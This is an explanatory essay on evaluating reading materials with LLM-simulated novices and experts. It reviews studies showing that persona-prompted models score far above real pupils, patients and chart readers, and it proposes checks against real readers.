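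Readers tended to answer more questions correctly about summaries they rated highly, but the relationship was weak. Normalized accuracy was 0.034 higher for each standard deviation increase in simplicity rating. If accuracy is scaled from 0 to 1, this is about a tenth of a question on the three-question test.

People's statements about their own expertise were even less reliable. Workers who called themselves experts on a summary's topic got all three questions wrong 51% of the time, compared with 13% for those who had never encountered the topic. The study excluded people with medical training, so many of these "experts" were probably overconfident or not paying attention, and a simulated expert that matched them would not reliably show how specialists read.

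### What a good rating is worth

Ratings and test scores sometimes agree. In *ReLay*, 50 people without medical backgrounds each read three expert-written summaries, then three that a language model had personalized for them after they questioned a chatbot about the research. They rated the personalized summaries higher and scored better on questions about them. The expert-written summaries always came first, so practice may have contributed, and people may also have learned from the chatbot's answers. The ratings alone could not have shown that people also understood the personalized summaries better.

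Opinions are enough for some decisions. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (2025) is a blinded randomized trial of summaries for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Assessors considered two-thirds of the ChatGPT-4o summaries acceptable to accompany the reviews, compared with a third of the human-written ones, and also rated the ChatGPT-4o summaries more readable. These results are useful to a publisher who wants to know which summaries editors will accept, but they don't establish which ones patients would understand better.

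Low ratings are also useful to a hospital, because a patient who finds a page hard may stop reading or phone the ward, even if they could have answered questions about it. A high rating from a simulated patient is evidence that the page feels manageable, though weaker evidence than a high rating from real patients.

Neither would show that a patient had mistaken "NWB left lower extremity" (non-weight-bearing on the left leg) for a note to the physiotherapist and was about to walk home on the injured leg.

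## Simulated novices on comprehension tests

A simulated novice is useful on a comprehension test only if it fails where real novices fail. If the patient who misread "NWB left lower extremity" took the test, the answers would reveal the mistake. A simulated patient that knows the abbreviation will answer correctly, so the editor will see no reason to change the page.

### Six models take a children's reading test

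Balog and Bakken ran a pilot study of this with their Norwegian pupils, who read texts and answered questions about them in a 45-minute session. The pupils chose each text from a random pair and finished about seven on average. They gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions with fixed answer options about 156 texts. The researchers then gave six models the fifth-grader prompt and compared the models' answers with those of the target half of the pupils.

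| Readers | Correct answers | Divergence from target pupils' scores | Correlation with target pupils' item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target pupils | 68.7% | | |
| Held-out pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 | 0.326 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.290 |
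| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.246 |

Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so an average pupil got nine or ten wrong. An average simulated pupil got about one wrong, or none. For both OpenAI and Gemini, the stronger of the two models scored higher than the weaker one. The differences are small but much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.1 percentage points. An editor who upgrades to a stronger model may therefore get a less realistic novice.

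Some of the gap arises because children get tired and bored, and some click on an answer without thinking. Balog and Bakken list fatigue, motivation and test anxiety among the factors their simulations leave out. The pilot therefore overstates how much better the models understood the texts than the pupils could have when alert and motivated. This distinction might not matter to a hospital, since its patients are also tired and anxious.

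### Why random guessing looks more human

Random guessing diverged less from the pupils' scores than any of the models did, even though its average was 31 points below the pupils' average and the models' averages were only 27 to 30 points above it. This can happen because the divergence depends only on how much the scores overlap. Guessers' scores vary by luck around 38%, and some weak pupils score in that range. The simulated pupils' scores cluster tightly near 100%, and few children score that high.

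Balog and Bakken conclude that the models lack human limitations, not ability. That seems right, but the result is also a reason for caution about the measure. A guesser doesn't read the text, so its expected score is 38% whether the text is clear, muddled or missing, and it can't help anyone choose between two explanations. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that similar scores can mislead because they don't show how a group's knowledge is distributed over the questions. Here, though, the guesser also matches people's item difficulties more closely than any model does, because some questions are hard to get right by luck. The surest way to detect a guesser is to change the text and see whether its score changes.

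### Lowering the score on purpose

Balog and Bakken tried to lower two models' scores with the "below-average" persona, which also asked for realistic mistakes on the harder questions, and by changing correct answers to wrong ones at random. They flipped each correct answer with probability

$$p = \frac{a_0 - a^*}{a_0}$$

where a₀ is the model's accuracy and a* is the pupils'. For Llama this is (0.966 − 0.687)/0.966, or about 29% of its correct answers.

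| Simulated pupils | Gap in mean accuracy (points) | Divergence | Item difficulty, Pearson | Item difficulty, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, typical pupil | 27.9 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 0.179 |
| Llama, below-average pupil | 27.7 | 0.661 | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| Llama, answers flipped | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.216 | 0.065 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, typical pupil | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.290 | 0.220 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, below-average pupil | 7.3 | 0.106 | 0.340 | 0.320 |
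| Gemini Flash-Lite, answers flipped | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The new persona had little effect on Llama. It led Gemini to make more mistakes, which brought the distribution of its scores much closer to the pupils'. But those mistakes were not much more likely to fall on the questions that children get wrong, and Gemini's item difficulties still matched the pupils' no better than random guessing did.

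The instruction is harder to follow than it looks because each prompt contained only one question, so the model couldn't keep count of its mistakes. To get two-thirds of the answers right, it had to answer wrongly at random about a third of the time, or judge from a single question whether a weak reader would miss it. This may be why Llama failed, though Gemini faced the same difficulty.

Flipping answers reduced the divergence to about 0.1, close to what the same authors' memory-limited simulator achieved with these models, but still more than 15 times the divergence between the two halves of the real pupils. The remaining difference probably arises because some real pupils read much better than others, while the simulated pupils, like repeated samples from one persona, differ mostly by chance after the flipping.

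The clearer failure is in which questions the simulated pupils missed. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the questions from hardest to easiest, fell to 0.065 for Llama and 0.090 for Gemini. The Pearson correlation hardly fell, probably because each model had a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Those questions still stand out after the flipping and keep the Pearson correlation high, while chance now determines the order of the hundreds of questions that the model used to get right every time. An editor who used the flipped answers to find weak passages would mostly be choosing passages at random.

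### Where the excess knowledge comes from

One test question is which colour of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve if you wish for love, with yellow, red and green as the options. A model playing a fifth-grader has the whole text in its prompt when it answers, so it only has to match the question to the sentence about Brazil. It may also have learned the custom in training. The persona prompt describes a child but doesn't remove the text or anything the model learned in training.

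There is good evidence that access to the text matters. When Balog and Bakken removed the text and made the models answer from a few recorded facts, all six moved closer to the pupils' scores, although the prompt still described the same fifth-grader. The questions also fit this explanation, since 668 of the 750 are about information stated or implied in a particular place in the text.

The results for the other 82 questions, which require connecting several parts of a text or judging it as a whole, are harder to interpret. For Llama and Gemini Flash-Lite, the divergence was about 0.28 on these questions, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 on questions about locating information. Balog and Bakken attribute this to the models making more human-like errors when they have to draw inferences. The item correlations support this explanation, especially for Gemini, where they rose from 0.252 to 0.405. But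 the gap in accuracy was no smaller. Each pupil also answered only about three of these questions, so many children would have got them all right and scored the same as the simulated pupils, which alone would lower the divergence.

Access to a text can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happens when there is no text. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, had three models from different companies answer 379 multiple-choice algebra questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, while playing five students. These ranged from a near-expert to a "struggling student who has low mastery of most algebra concepts". The models answered between 96.8% and 100% of the questions correctly whichever student they were playing. Even without a human control group, it is clear that a student who has mastered little algebra would not score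 97%. The questions came from the College Board's question bank, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but they would then have failed to set aside that knowledge too when playing the weaker students.

How much each cause contributed to the reading scores is unknown. Balog and Bakken report no run in which the models answered the questions without seeing the text. Like the test before reading in a measurement of knowledge gain, such a run would show how many questions the models could answer from general knowledge or by eliminating implausible options.

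Explanations for why the instruction doesn't make a model hold back its knowledge are more speculative. A persona easily changes a model's style. A model asked to explain something as a ten-year-old will use short sentences and mention its teacher. In the pilot, each answer was a letter or a true-or-false value, so the persona could show only through mistakes. The usual explanation for the lack of mistakes is training. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to developers optimizing models to produce correct, high-quality answers. Aher and colleagues similarly suspected training for truthfulness. The training explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't confirm it. A better test would give the same persona to one model before and after that training.

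Models can give wrong answers when the instruction is specific enough. An and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Xinyi Lu and Xu Wang told a model which concepts a student had mastered and which ones confused the student, then asked it to predict the student's answers. The predicted answers were correct 85.2% of the time on mastered concepts and 11.0% on confused ones. If the questions had four options, 11% is worse than guessing, so the model may have treated "confused" as "always wrong". This is the opposite of the fifth-grader's mistake, and it suggests that a vague persona fails partly because the model has to work out what the person doesn't know.

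*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the conflict that arises when a capable model has to play someone who is partly ignorant. It argues that a valid simulation has to specify which knowledge, strategies and resources the learner can access at a given moment. The description "a typical 10-11 year old student" specifies none of these.

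### Stating ability as a number

Test designers already have a precise way to state how able somebody is. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach to test scores, gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. Typically, 0 is the average ability and one unit is a standard deviation. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

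$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here a high b means a hard question, unlike the "item difficulty" in the tables, which is the share of correct answers. A student with θ = −1.5 has an 18% chance of correctly answering a question with b = 0. One could tell a model to "respond as a student with θ = −1.5" and calculate how often it should be right. If it answered 97% of the questions with b = 0 correctly, it would be performing like a student with θ = 3.5, which is 5 units too high.

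Kazunori Fukuhara and Benjamin Domingue call this kind of excess "over-knowledge" in the title of their 2026 conference paper, *Can LLMs interpret psychometric parameters?* In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) cite that paper to support their own finding that simulated pupils differ from their profiles mostly by being too competent.

Existing evidence suggests that models can't make much use of an ability score alone. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexander Scarlatos and others in which the alignment between stated ability and the model's answers was only 0.02 to 0.04 when the researchers just put the score, θ, in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model for the task raised this to 0.73 to 0.77. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody had trained the models to interpret this scale before the fine-tuning.

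WestEd's *NCSA Response Prediction* (2026) describes a small trial in which a model generated ten answers at each of six ability levels for five reading questions meant for American eighth-graders. WestEd, an education research organization, later dropped the only question scored as simply right or wrong, because the model couldn't produce meaningful variation in the answers. If every answer is good enough to be marked right, this kind of scoring hides small differences in quality that partial credit can still show.

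Describing the levels in words seems to work better. Zhou and colleagues report that Acquaye and others (2026) had models play students at the four official achievement levels of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, in the same proportions as in the real population. The simulated difficulty of the mathematics questions correlated with the real difficulty at 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 in the Norwegian pilot. A correlation that high would help someone who has to sort new questions from easy to hard. The difference may be partly because some mathematics questions are hard for models as well as for children, while most of the Norwegian questions only require finding something in a text.

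Simulated novices can rank questions well by difficulty and still score much too high, so a good ranking doesn't show how many people would understand a page.

### A ceiling hides the better explanation

A simulated novice that scores too high may still help an editor choose between two pages. If its scores are too high by the same amount for both, the better page still scores higher. In this invented example, the hospital has two versions of its page. It collects one answer from each of 200 patients, 100 per version, and another 100 answers per version from a simulated novice.

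| Readers (invented results) | Version A correct | Version B correct | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 55% | 75% | 20 points | 6.6 points |
| Simulated novice | 97% | 98% | 1 point | 2.2 points |

The standard error shows how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the hospital repeated the test. With n answers for each version, it is

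$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

The difference between the patients' scores on the two versions is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The simulated novice's difference is less than half a standard error, or one answer. From the simulated result, the editor would reasonably conclude that both versions are excellent and print the shorter one. If that is version A, nearly half of the patients' answers about it will be wrong.

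A constant error would have been harmless. A simulated novice that scored 20 points too high on both versions would get 75% and 95%, and the editor would still pick version B. But an error as large as the 28 points in the Norwegian pilot can't be constant, because adding it to the patients' 75% on version B gives 103%. The closer real readers get to a perfect score, the less the simulated novice can exceed their score, so its results can hide the improvement from A to B.

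This happens even if the excess is constant on the θ scale. An excess of about 3.3 units of ability raises a score of 55% to 97% and a score of 75% to 98.8%. Such a simulator would respond to the better page as it should, but a 20-point improvement would show up as less than 2 points.

The editor could easily collect more simulated answers, but would need about 4,400 for each version to make the difference between 97% and 98% as clear as the patients' result. Even then, the result would show only that the model does slightly better with version B. With accuracy this high, the whole difference could come from one badly worded question that has nothing to do with what confuses patients.

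The editor could bring the simulated novice's score below the ceiling by asking harder questions, such as ones about the trial's confidence intervals or exclusion criteria. But a patient taking the drug doesn't need to know either, and rewriting the page to raise the score on those questions could easily make it harder to read.

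## Whether simulated novices and experts differ as real ones do

Suppose the hospital also writes a version of its page for doctors. If a simulated patient and a simulated cardiologist answer questions about both versions equally well, the editor can't tell which version suits which readers.

That would be flattening between levels. Flattening within a level means that all the simulated novices answer alike, although only some real novices understand the page. Suppose equal numbers of novices and experts take a test of ten questions.

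| Readers (invented results) | Novices' scores | Experts' scores | Variance between levels | Variance within levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | half 2, half 6 | half 7, half 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Simulator A | half 7, half 9 | half 7, half 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulator B | all 4 | all 8 | 4 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to the total variance of the scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid L]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid L)\big]$$

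Here S is a reader's score and L is the reader's level. The first term is the variance of the two levels' average scores, and the second is the average of the variances within each level.

With simulator A, the editor would conclude that a page fit for doctors is also fit for patients. Simulator B gets both averages right, enough to show that patients need a simpler page. But if the hospital asks how many patients would get fewer than three questions right, simulator B predicts none, when in fact half would. Differences among readers at the same level therefore matter most for safety and for finding a mistake that only some patients make.

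Choosing a version for each audience depends on one more quantity, which is how much more novices gain from the simpler version than experts do:

$$D = (N_B - N_A) - (E_B - E_A)$$

In August and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, the simpler version raised ease-of-reading ratings by 1.645 points among newcomers to the topic and by 0.093 points among people who had published on it, a difference of about 1.55 points. A simulator could reproduce the gap between novices and experts on the original version and still get this difference wrong, because its novices might gain nothing from the simpler one.

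### Three levels of chart literacy

Panda tested differences between levels directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each of the 53 chart-reading questions ten times with the low, medium and high-literacy personas, and ten times with no persona. The human results come from the 191 online workers who took the test when its designers validated it.

| | Low | Medium | High | No persona | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
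| Correct, charts shown as images | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Correct, charts described in text | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | |
| Rank correlation with people's item difficulty, images | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.44 | |

With images, the three personas answered about 40, 39 and 40 questions correctly. By Panda's definitions, a low reader gets at most 27 right and a high reader at least 42, so real people at the two levels differ by at least 15 questions. All three personas scored like medium readers, which is much too high for the low persona and slightly too low for the high one.

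The low and high personas both got 25% of answers wrong, which suggests that the mistakes were mostly the model's own. An evaluator who had run only the low persona might have taken them as a sign that the prompt was working. On questions about finding clusters of points, for example, every persona was right half the time, compared with 74% for people. (This figure and the next two combine images and text.) On stacked bar charts, the low persona outscored the high one, 91% to 67%, while people scored 50%. Panda doesn't explain why a prompt describing a weak reader would raise the score. Perhaps mentioning that the person confuses axis labels with values leads the model to check the labels.

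Personas with equal total scores could still differ on the questions that separate high scorers from low scorers. The published human results aren't split by level, so Panda couldn't compare the low persona with low scorers. Instead, it used each question's discrimination, which measures how well the question separates people who do well on the whole test from people who do badly. If the personas behaved like real readers, the gap between the high and low personas would be widest on the most discriminating questions. But the correlation between gap and discrimination was −0.08 with images and −0.15 with text.

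With 53 questions, the first figure has a 95% interval of about −0.34 to 0.19, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when both personas get nearly everything right, there are few differences between them to correlate.

Without a persona, the model's item difficulties were closer to people's than with one, and across the study its answers diverged less from theirs (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.289, compared with 0.328 to 0.343 with personas).

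Personas did better when Panda had the model rate the beauty of three charts on a seven-point scale. All three personas ranked the charts in the same order as people did, though they gave higher ratings than people did. Without a persona, the model swapped the top two. Three charts can be ordered in only six ways, so the match is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that a persona changes a model's opinions more easily than its competence.

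Panda's study is a single-author preprint that tested one model on charts. Prose lacks the visual difficulty that kept the image scores down, so simulated readers of prose probably behave more like the personas that received text descriptions. An and colleagues' algebra experiment showed the same pattern as those personas.

### A textbook effect, reproduced

The best-known finding about matching explanations to expertise is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes less useful as they learn and can eventually hinder them. A beginner who faces an algebra problem without a method has to search for one, which leaves little working memory for learning. A worked solution removes the search. Someone who already has a method gains nothing from the solution but still has to read it and reconcile it with what they know.

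In a 2024 study, *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill reproduced part of this effect with a language model. They copied the design of a 2004 experiment in which Slava Kalyuga and John Sweller used a test to divide 42 Year 9 pupils at a Sydney girls' school into a more and a less knowledgeable half. Within each half, some pupils practised on eight geometry problems, and the others got the same problems with full solutions to every second one. Afterwards, the less knowledgeable pupils did significantly better if they had seen solutions, but there was no significant difference among the more knowledgeable.

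He-Yueya and colleagues used 120 written profiles instead of pupils, and algebra word problems instead of geometry. Each profile rated an eighth-grader from 1 to 5 on setting up systems of equations and on solving them. Given a profile and a lesson, GPT-3.5 estimated the probability that the student would solve each of eight test problems. The student's score was the average of these estimates. The results had the same pattern as in 2004. Solutions helped weak students significantly more than practice did, and made no significant difference to strong ones.

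This is evidence that a model can judge the same lesson differently for different students, which Panda's personas did not do on their test. But neither the pupils nor the model showed a reversal, because the strong students did no worse with solutions. The 120 profiles also contain far less information than 120 pupils. Two ratings from 1 to 5 allow only 25 different profiles, and He-Yueya and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so identical prompts should have produced nearly identical answers. The significance tests treat these repeats as separate students.

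More importantly for simulated readers, GPT-3.5 predicted students' scores rather than playing a student. He-Yueya and colleagues chose this approach because role-play had failed. They had told GPT-4 that it was "a student who is initially ignorant", shown it a transcript of a video lesson a few sentences at a time, and tested it on 14 word problems. The prompt added that a new skill typically takes five to ten practices to learn and that the student had done none, but GPT-4 solved about 40% of the problems after six sentences of the lesson.

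#### Recalled or worked out?

He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's training data probably included descriptions of the expertise reversal effect. They reply that they never mentioned the earlier studies in their prompts or labelled a lesson as practice or worked examples, and that the algebra materials were new. The model also reproduced a second finding, that varied problems help students who see solutions but not students who work without them.

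Their reply makes it unlikely that the model simply repeated a published result, but the model may still have applied a general rule. If a prompt gives a student's skill as 1 out of 5 and then prints solutions step by step, the model could apply the rule "worked examples help beginners" whatever the solutions teach. In the example that He-Yueya and colleagues print, the worked problem is to find how much sugar a pound cake needs if a brownie recipe takes 350 grams and the cake takes 270 more, which requires one addition. The test problem is to find the ages of two sisters from their sum and difference, which requires handling two unknowns. A weak student might learn very little about the second problem from the first, though the lesson's other solutions may have been better preparation.

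An evaluator could separate the two possibilities by keeping the look of the lesson but making its content useless, for instance by replacing each solution with a correct solution to an unrelated problem. A model that applies the rule would still predict a large benefit for weak students, while one that follows the lesson would predict almost none. Another test would use an experiment published after the model's training, preferably one with a surprising result.

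Experienced teachers also use textbook rules, and the rule is often right. But a rule about worked examples can't help an editor choose between two explanations of relative risk that are both worked examples, because that choice requires a judgement about their content.

### When groups differ too much

Personas can also produce very large differences between groups. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies with simulated users, conducted for companies and other partners. In one, 800 simulated professionals checked an AI assistant's decision that a patient was eligible for a cancer drug trial. The assistant had overlooked an unconfirmed genetic test and a medicine that ruled the patient out. Each professional chose whether to prioritize the genetic evidence, the medicines, or a check of every requirement.

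With GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.5% of the pharmacists chose the medicines, all the molecular specialists chose the genetic evidence, and 97% of the research coordinators chose the complete check, as did 80.5% of the clinical investigators. Zhu and colleagues summarize the association between profession and choice with Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

χ² measures how far the choices depart from those expected if every group chose alike, n is the number of respondents, and k is the smaller of the number of groups and the number of options (here 3). V is 0 when profession and choice are unrelated and 1 when profession completely determines the choice. It was 0.928 with the personas and 0.063 without them.

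Without persona descriptions, the four "professions" were the same model under different identification numbers, and four such groups of 200 would give a V of about 0.06 by chance alone. The drop to 0.063 therefore shows that the descriptions caused the differences between professions, but it can't show whether they made those differences too large.

Nobody gave the same record to real pharmacists and coordinators, so there is no human benchmark for 0.928. It would be surprising if 199 of 200 real pharmacists agreed on a choice of priorities. The personas also specified each profession's responsibilities and what it should review, so the simulated pharmacists chose the medicines partly because their descriptions directed them to. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that both problems limit what the study shows about real professionals. Three models from different companies gave the same most common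 choice for each profession, but that agreement may also come from the descriptions, which all three received.

In the discharge study, which compared simulated readers with human ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overstated the difficulties of people without a degree.

The same simulation can exaggerate some differences between groups and flatten others. In another of Zhu and colleagues' studies, 1,000 simulated scientists chose which open question in immunology to investigate next. Molecular geneticists chose quite differently from senior investigators (V = 0.46), and doctoral students and computational biologists chose somewhat differently from them (V = 0.25 to 0.26). The groups did not differ at all on a check of whether they had understood the evidence. The check may have been so easy that real scientists would all have passed it too. But the same result would be expected if a persona gives the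 model a profession's preferences without changing its understanding. An editor could easily mistake disagreement between the simulated groups for a difference in how they understood the page.

### The argument against fixed personas

A description such as "an adult with no medical training" stays the same whatever the person is reading and whenever they read it. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that this is a design defect that neither a longer description nor a larger model can fix. They start from personality research showing that one person's behaviour varies more between situations than people vary from one another. The same person can be formal at work and joke with friends at dinner.

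Their proof concerns how a particular person reacts to a particular situation. In terms of reading, take a patient's score on one page and remove the part due to the patient's general ability and the part due to the page's general difficulty. Harry and Feng split what remains in two:

$$R_{p,c} = m(\lambda_p, c) + \Delta_{p,c}$$

The first part is how patients of this patient's type (λ) typically react to page c. People who are nervous about numbers, for instance, may do especially badly on a page full of percentages. The second part, Δ, is specific to the individual. This patient is also nervous about numbers, but she follows the page unusually well because her brother takes the same drug.

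A simulator with a fixed persona produces its answer from the persona, the page and random noise. The proof makes two assumptions. Whoever wrote the persona knows nothing about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics, and the situations in which a person appears reveal nothing about it either. No ingredient of the answer then carries any information about Δ, so the two can't be correlated. If a little information leaks in, the covariance stays small:

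$$|\mathrm{Cov}(R^{\text{sim}}_{p,c}, \Delta_{p,c})| \le 4M^2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{2}}$$

M is a limit on the size of the remainders, ε₁ is the amount of information that leaks through the persona, and ε₂ is the amount that leaks through the choice of situation.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. A persona that includes "your brother takes this drug" violates the first assumption, and so does a persona built from the patient's answers about earlier pages, as Harry and Feng accept. The second assumption holds if the evaluator assigns pages at random, but not if patients pick pages about their own illnesses.

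The argument also seems to cover Harry and Feng's alternative, in which the program first uses stored facts about the person and the situation to select a suitable identity, such as "parent", and the model then acts it out. The identity can carry information about Δ only if those facts do, and in that case one could write the facts into a fixed persona.

The proof is less damaging for an editor than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns matching individuals, and the hospital rarely needs to know how one named patient will read a page. It doesn't rule out that a set of different fixed personas could have the right average or spread of scores, and it doesn't address whether simulated novices differ from simulated experts as real ones do.

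Harry and Feng's results are more worrying. They compared simulated people with 1,667 Reddit users who had each written three posts in different forums. Differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the real users' measured personality traits. For the simulated people, the figure was 91% with fixed personas, 80% when the prompt named the forum, and 28.5% with Harry and Feng's own design. None of the designs captured much of what was peculiar to an individual, with correlations of 0.026 or less.

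The 1% figure can't be assumed to apply to comprehension, because the tone of a post depends heavily on where someone writes it, whereas a person who doesn't understand percentages will struggle with them in most texts. If differences between people accounted for only 1% of the variation in scores on a reading test, the test would be useless for telling strong readers from weak ones.

The second experiment used a published survey in which 829 Black American adults rated advertisements for a clinical trial. One advertisement, about managing blood pressure, did relatively worse among people with either high or low trust in the healthcare system than among neutral people. Comparing each of these two groups with neutral people on three ratings gave six differences. Fixed personas matched the direction of five. When Harry and Feng added one neutral sentence mentioning the advertisement's theme,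 the personas matched none. Guessing would match three on average, and the alternative design matched two. Without the extra sentence, five out of six would have looked like a success, so an evaluator who finds a realistic difference between simulated novices and experts should reword the prompt and check that the difference remains.

### Four checks for a simulated reader

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tests personas of people with low vision, colour blindness or hearing loss, and ends with four checks for anyone who simulates a viewer. A novice can see all the text on a page, whereas someone with low vision may miss the small print, so the sizes of Chen's effects may not apply to simulated readers, but the four checks apply well.

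One test is to compare the persona with real people who have the condition it simulates. For stated expertise, that means real readers at every level the evaluator intends to simulate. Chen had three recent models play viewers of subtitled films. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of the 27 English viewers. Every persona preferred two lines. An evaluator with data from deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers alone would have seen perfect agreement, although the models gave the same answer without any persona. Of the 22 group comparisons that Chen considered fair for each model, seven showed a clear difference between real groups, and no persona reproduced any of the seven. An editor who tests only patients could also mistake agreement for accurate simulation, because a simulated patient might match real ones on an easy page just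 by answering everything correctly.

Chen's second check is to compare the persona with a simple rule that uses only the facts in the prompt. For people with low vision, the prompt stated the smallest letters they could identify on an eye chart, and the rule assumed that they could read sentences of that size. No persona predicted people's reading limits better than this rule, largely because the models mostly copied the stated size. For the hospital, a rule might be that a novice misses every question that depends on a medical term the page doesn't explain, and gets the others right. If the simulated novice predicts patients' answers no better than that, the editor can use the rule instead. The model without a persona is another useful control, and Panda's personas did no better than it on the chart test.

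The third check is to look at individual questions and individual people as well as averages. When viewers chose between two ways of breaking a subtitle into lines, the choices of two models' personas correlated with people's at 0.05 and 0.14 across the subtitles, while two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.84. The third model chose the break that kept phrases together every time. The spread between individual viewers was 8 to 20 times smaller for the first two models than for people, and zero for the third. With real novices and experts, an evaluator can also calculate the gap between the levels on each question:

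$$g_q = d_q^{\text{expert}} - d_q^{\text{novice}}$$

Here d is the share of readers at that level who answer question q correctly. Correlating these gaps with the simulated ones shows whether the simulated novice lacks the knowledge that real novices lack.

The last check is to separate a model's estimates of how people answer from the answers it gives while playing a person. Chen told 14 models that they had blurred vision and asked them to name objects in clear photographs. The models still named 84% to 98% of the objects at the most severe stated loss, where people shown equally blurred photographs could only guess. But when Chen asked three of the models to estimate how well people with each level of eyesight would do, their estimates reproduced 80% to 98% of the real drop in accuracy. He-Yueya and colleagues found a similar contrast between GPT-4's role-play and GPT-3.5's predictions.

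An editor can therefore ask a model both to answer as a patient and to estimate what share of patients would answer correctly, as long as the results stay in separate columns, because they are different claims. The estimate may well be the better guide, but it can also be wrong. Two of Chen's three models estimated that a well-known optical illusion would fool almost nobody, although it strongly misleads people, and only the human results showed which estimates were wrong.

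## Questioning a simulated novice in conversation

Suppose the simulated patient rates the hospital's page 4 out of 5, and the editor then asks it to explain in its own words what the drug does. If it replies that the drug prevents a stroke in half of the people who take it, the editor has found a misunderstanding that the rating didn't reveal. The editor can offer a clearer explanation and see whether the reply changes. The simulated patient can also ask questions, which may show that the page assumes too much prior knowledge.

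*Conversational Explanations* (2025) sorted 358 questions that real readers without AI expertise asked about explanations of an AI model's predictions. Nearly a quarter (87) were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is. These questions showed that the explanations assumed knowledge their readers lacked, which a low rating would not have shown. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) proposes holding such conversations with simulated users with several personas and having a second model judge the transcripts.

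Some evidence suggests that simulated conversations can replace real ones for certain comparisons. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 450 conversations in which adults worked on maths problems with one of nine AI tutors and then rated the tutor. GPT-4o later played the users, and a model rated the tutors from these simulated conversations. Across 27 combinations of tutor and problem difficulty, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 with a plain prompt and 0.77 when the prompt included a profile of the user.

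That is high enough to help a developer choose between tutors, but it is weaker evidence about understanding. The profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was supposed to stand in for. The details that helped most described how people chat, such as message length and how they ask for clarification, and a simulated user can match these even if it understands far too much.

Simulated novices may also be too good at describing their confusion, since real readers can't ask about confusion they haven't noticed. Human raters in *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices* (2025) judged the dialogues good to excellent overall, but found the novices sometimes stated their difficulties too directly and with too little context.

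### Dropping a misconception too soon

In an invented example, a model plays a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, and so gets 45 for 82 − 47. The teacher asks where the 5 came from, and the simulated pupil answers in character, "Seven take away two." The teacher then asks, "Are you sure about that column?" and it replies, "Oh, I should have borrowed a ten. It's 35." The teacher had not mentioned borrowing. A child who had never understood borrowing would probably have said yes, and the teacher could have gone on to explain it. Because the simulated pupil has already corrected itself, the teacher can't test whether the explanation would have fixed the misconception.

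Xu and colleagues studied such failures in a system that lets trainee and practising teachers question simulated pupils. Each pupil has a written profile of what it knows, which mistakes it makes and what it must not learn. One of them, Raphael, has the same subtraction habit as the pupil above. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if someone took 30 from 325, the model answered 295, although Raphael's method gives 315.

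Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They distinguish it from metacognition leakage, in which the simulated pupil notices its own misconception or learns something it shouldn't, according to its profile.

| Scenario | Pupil utterances | Violations of the profile | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, grade 1 | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
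| Identifying a substance, grade 5 | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

*The last two columns give shares of the violations.*

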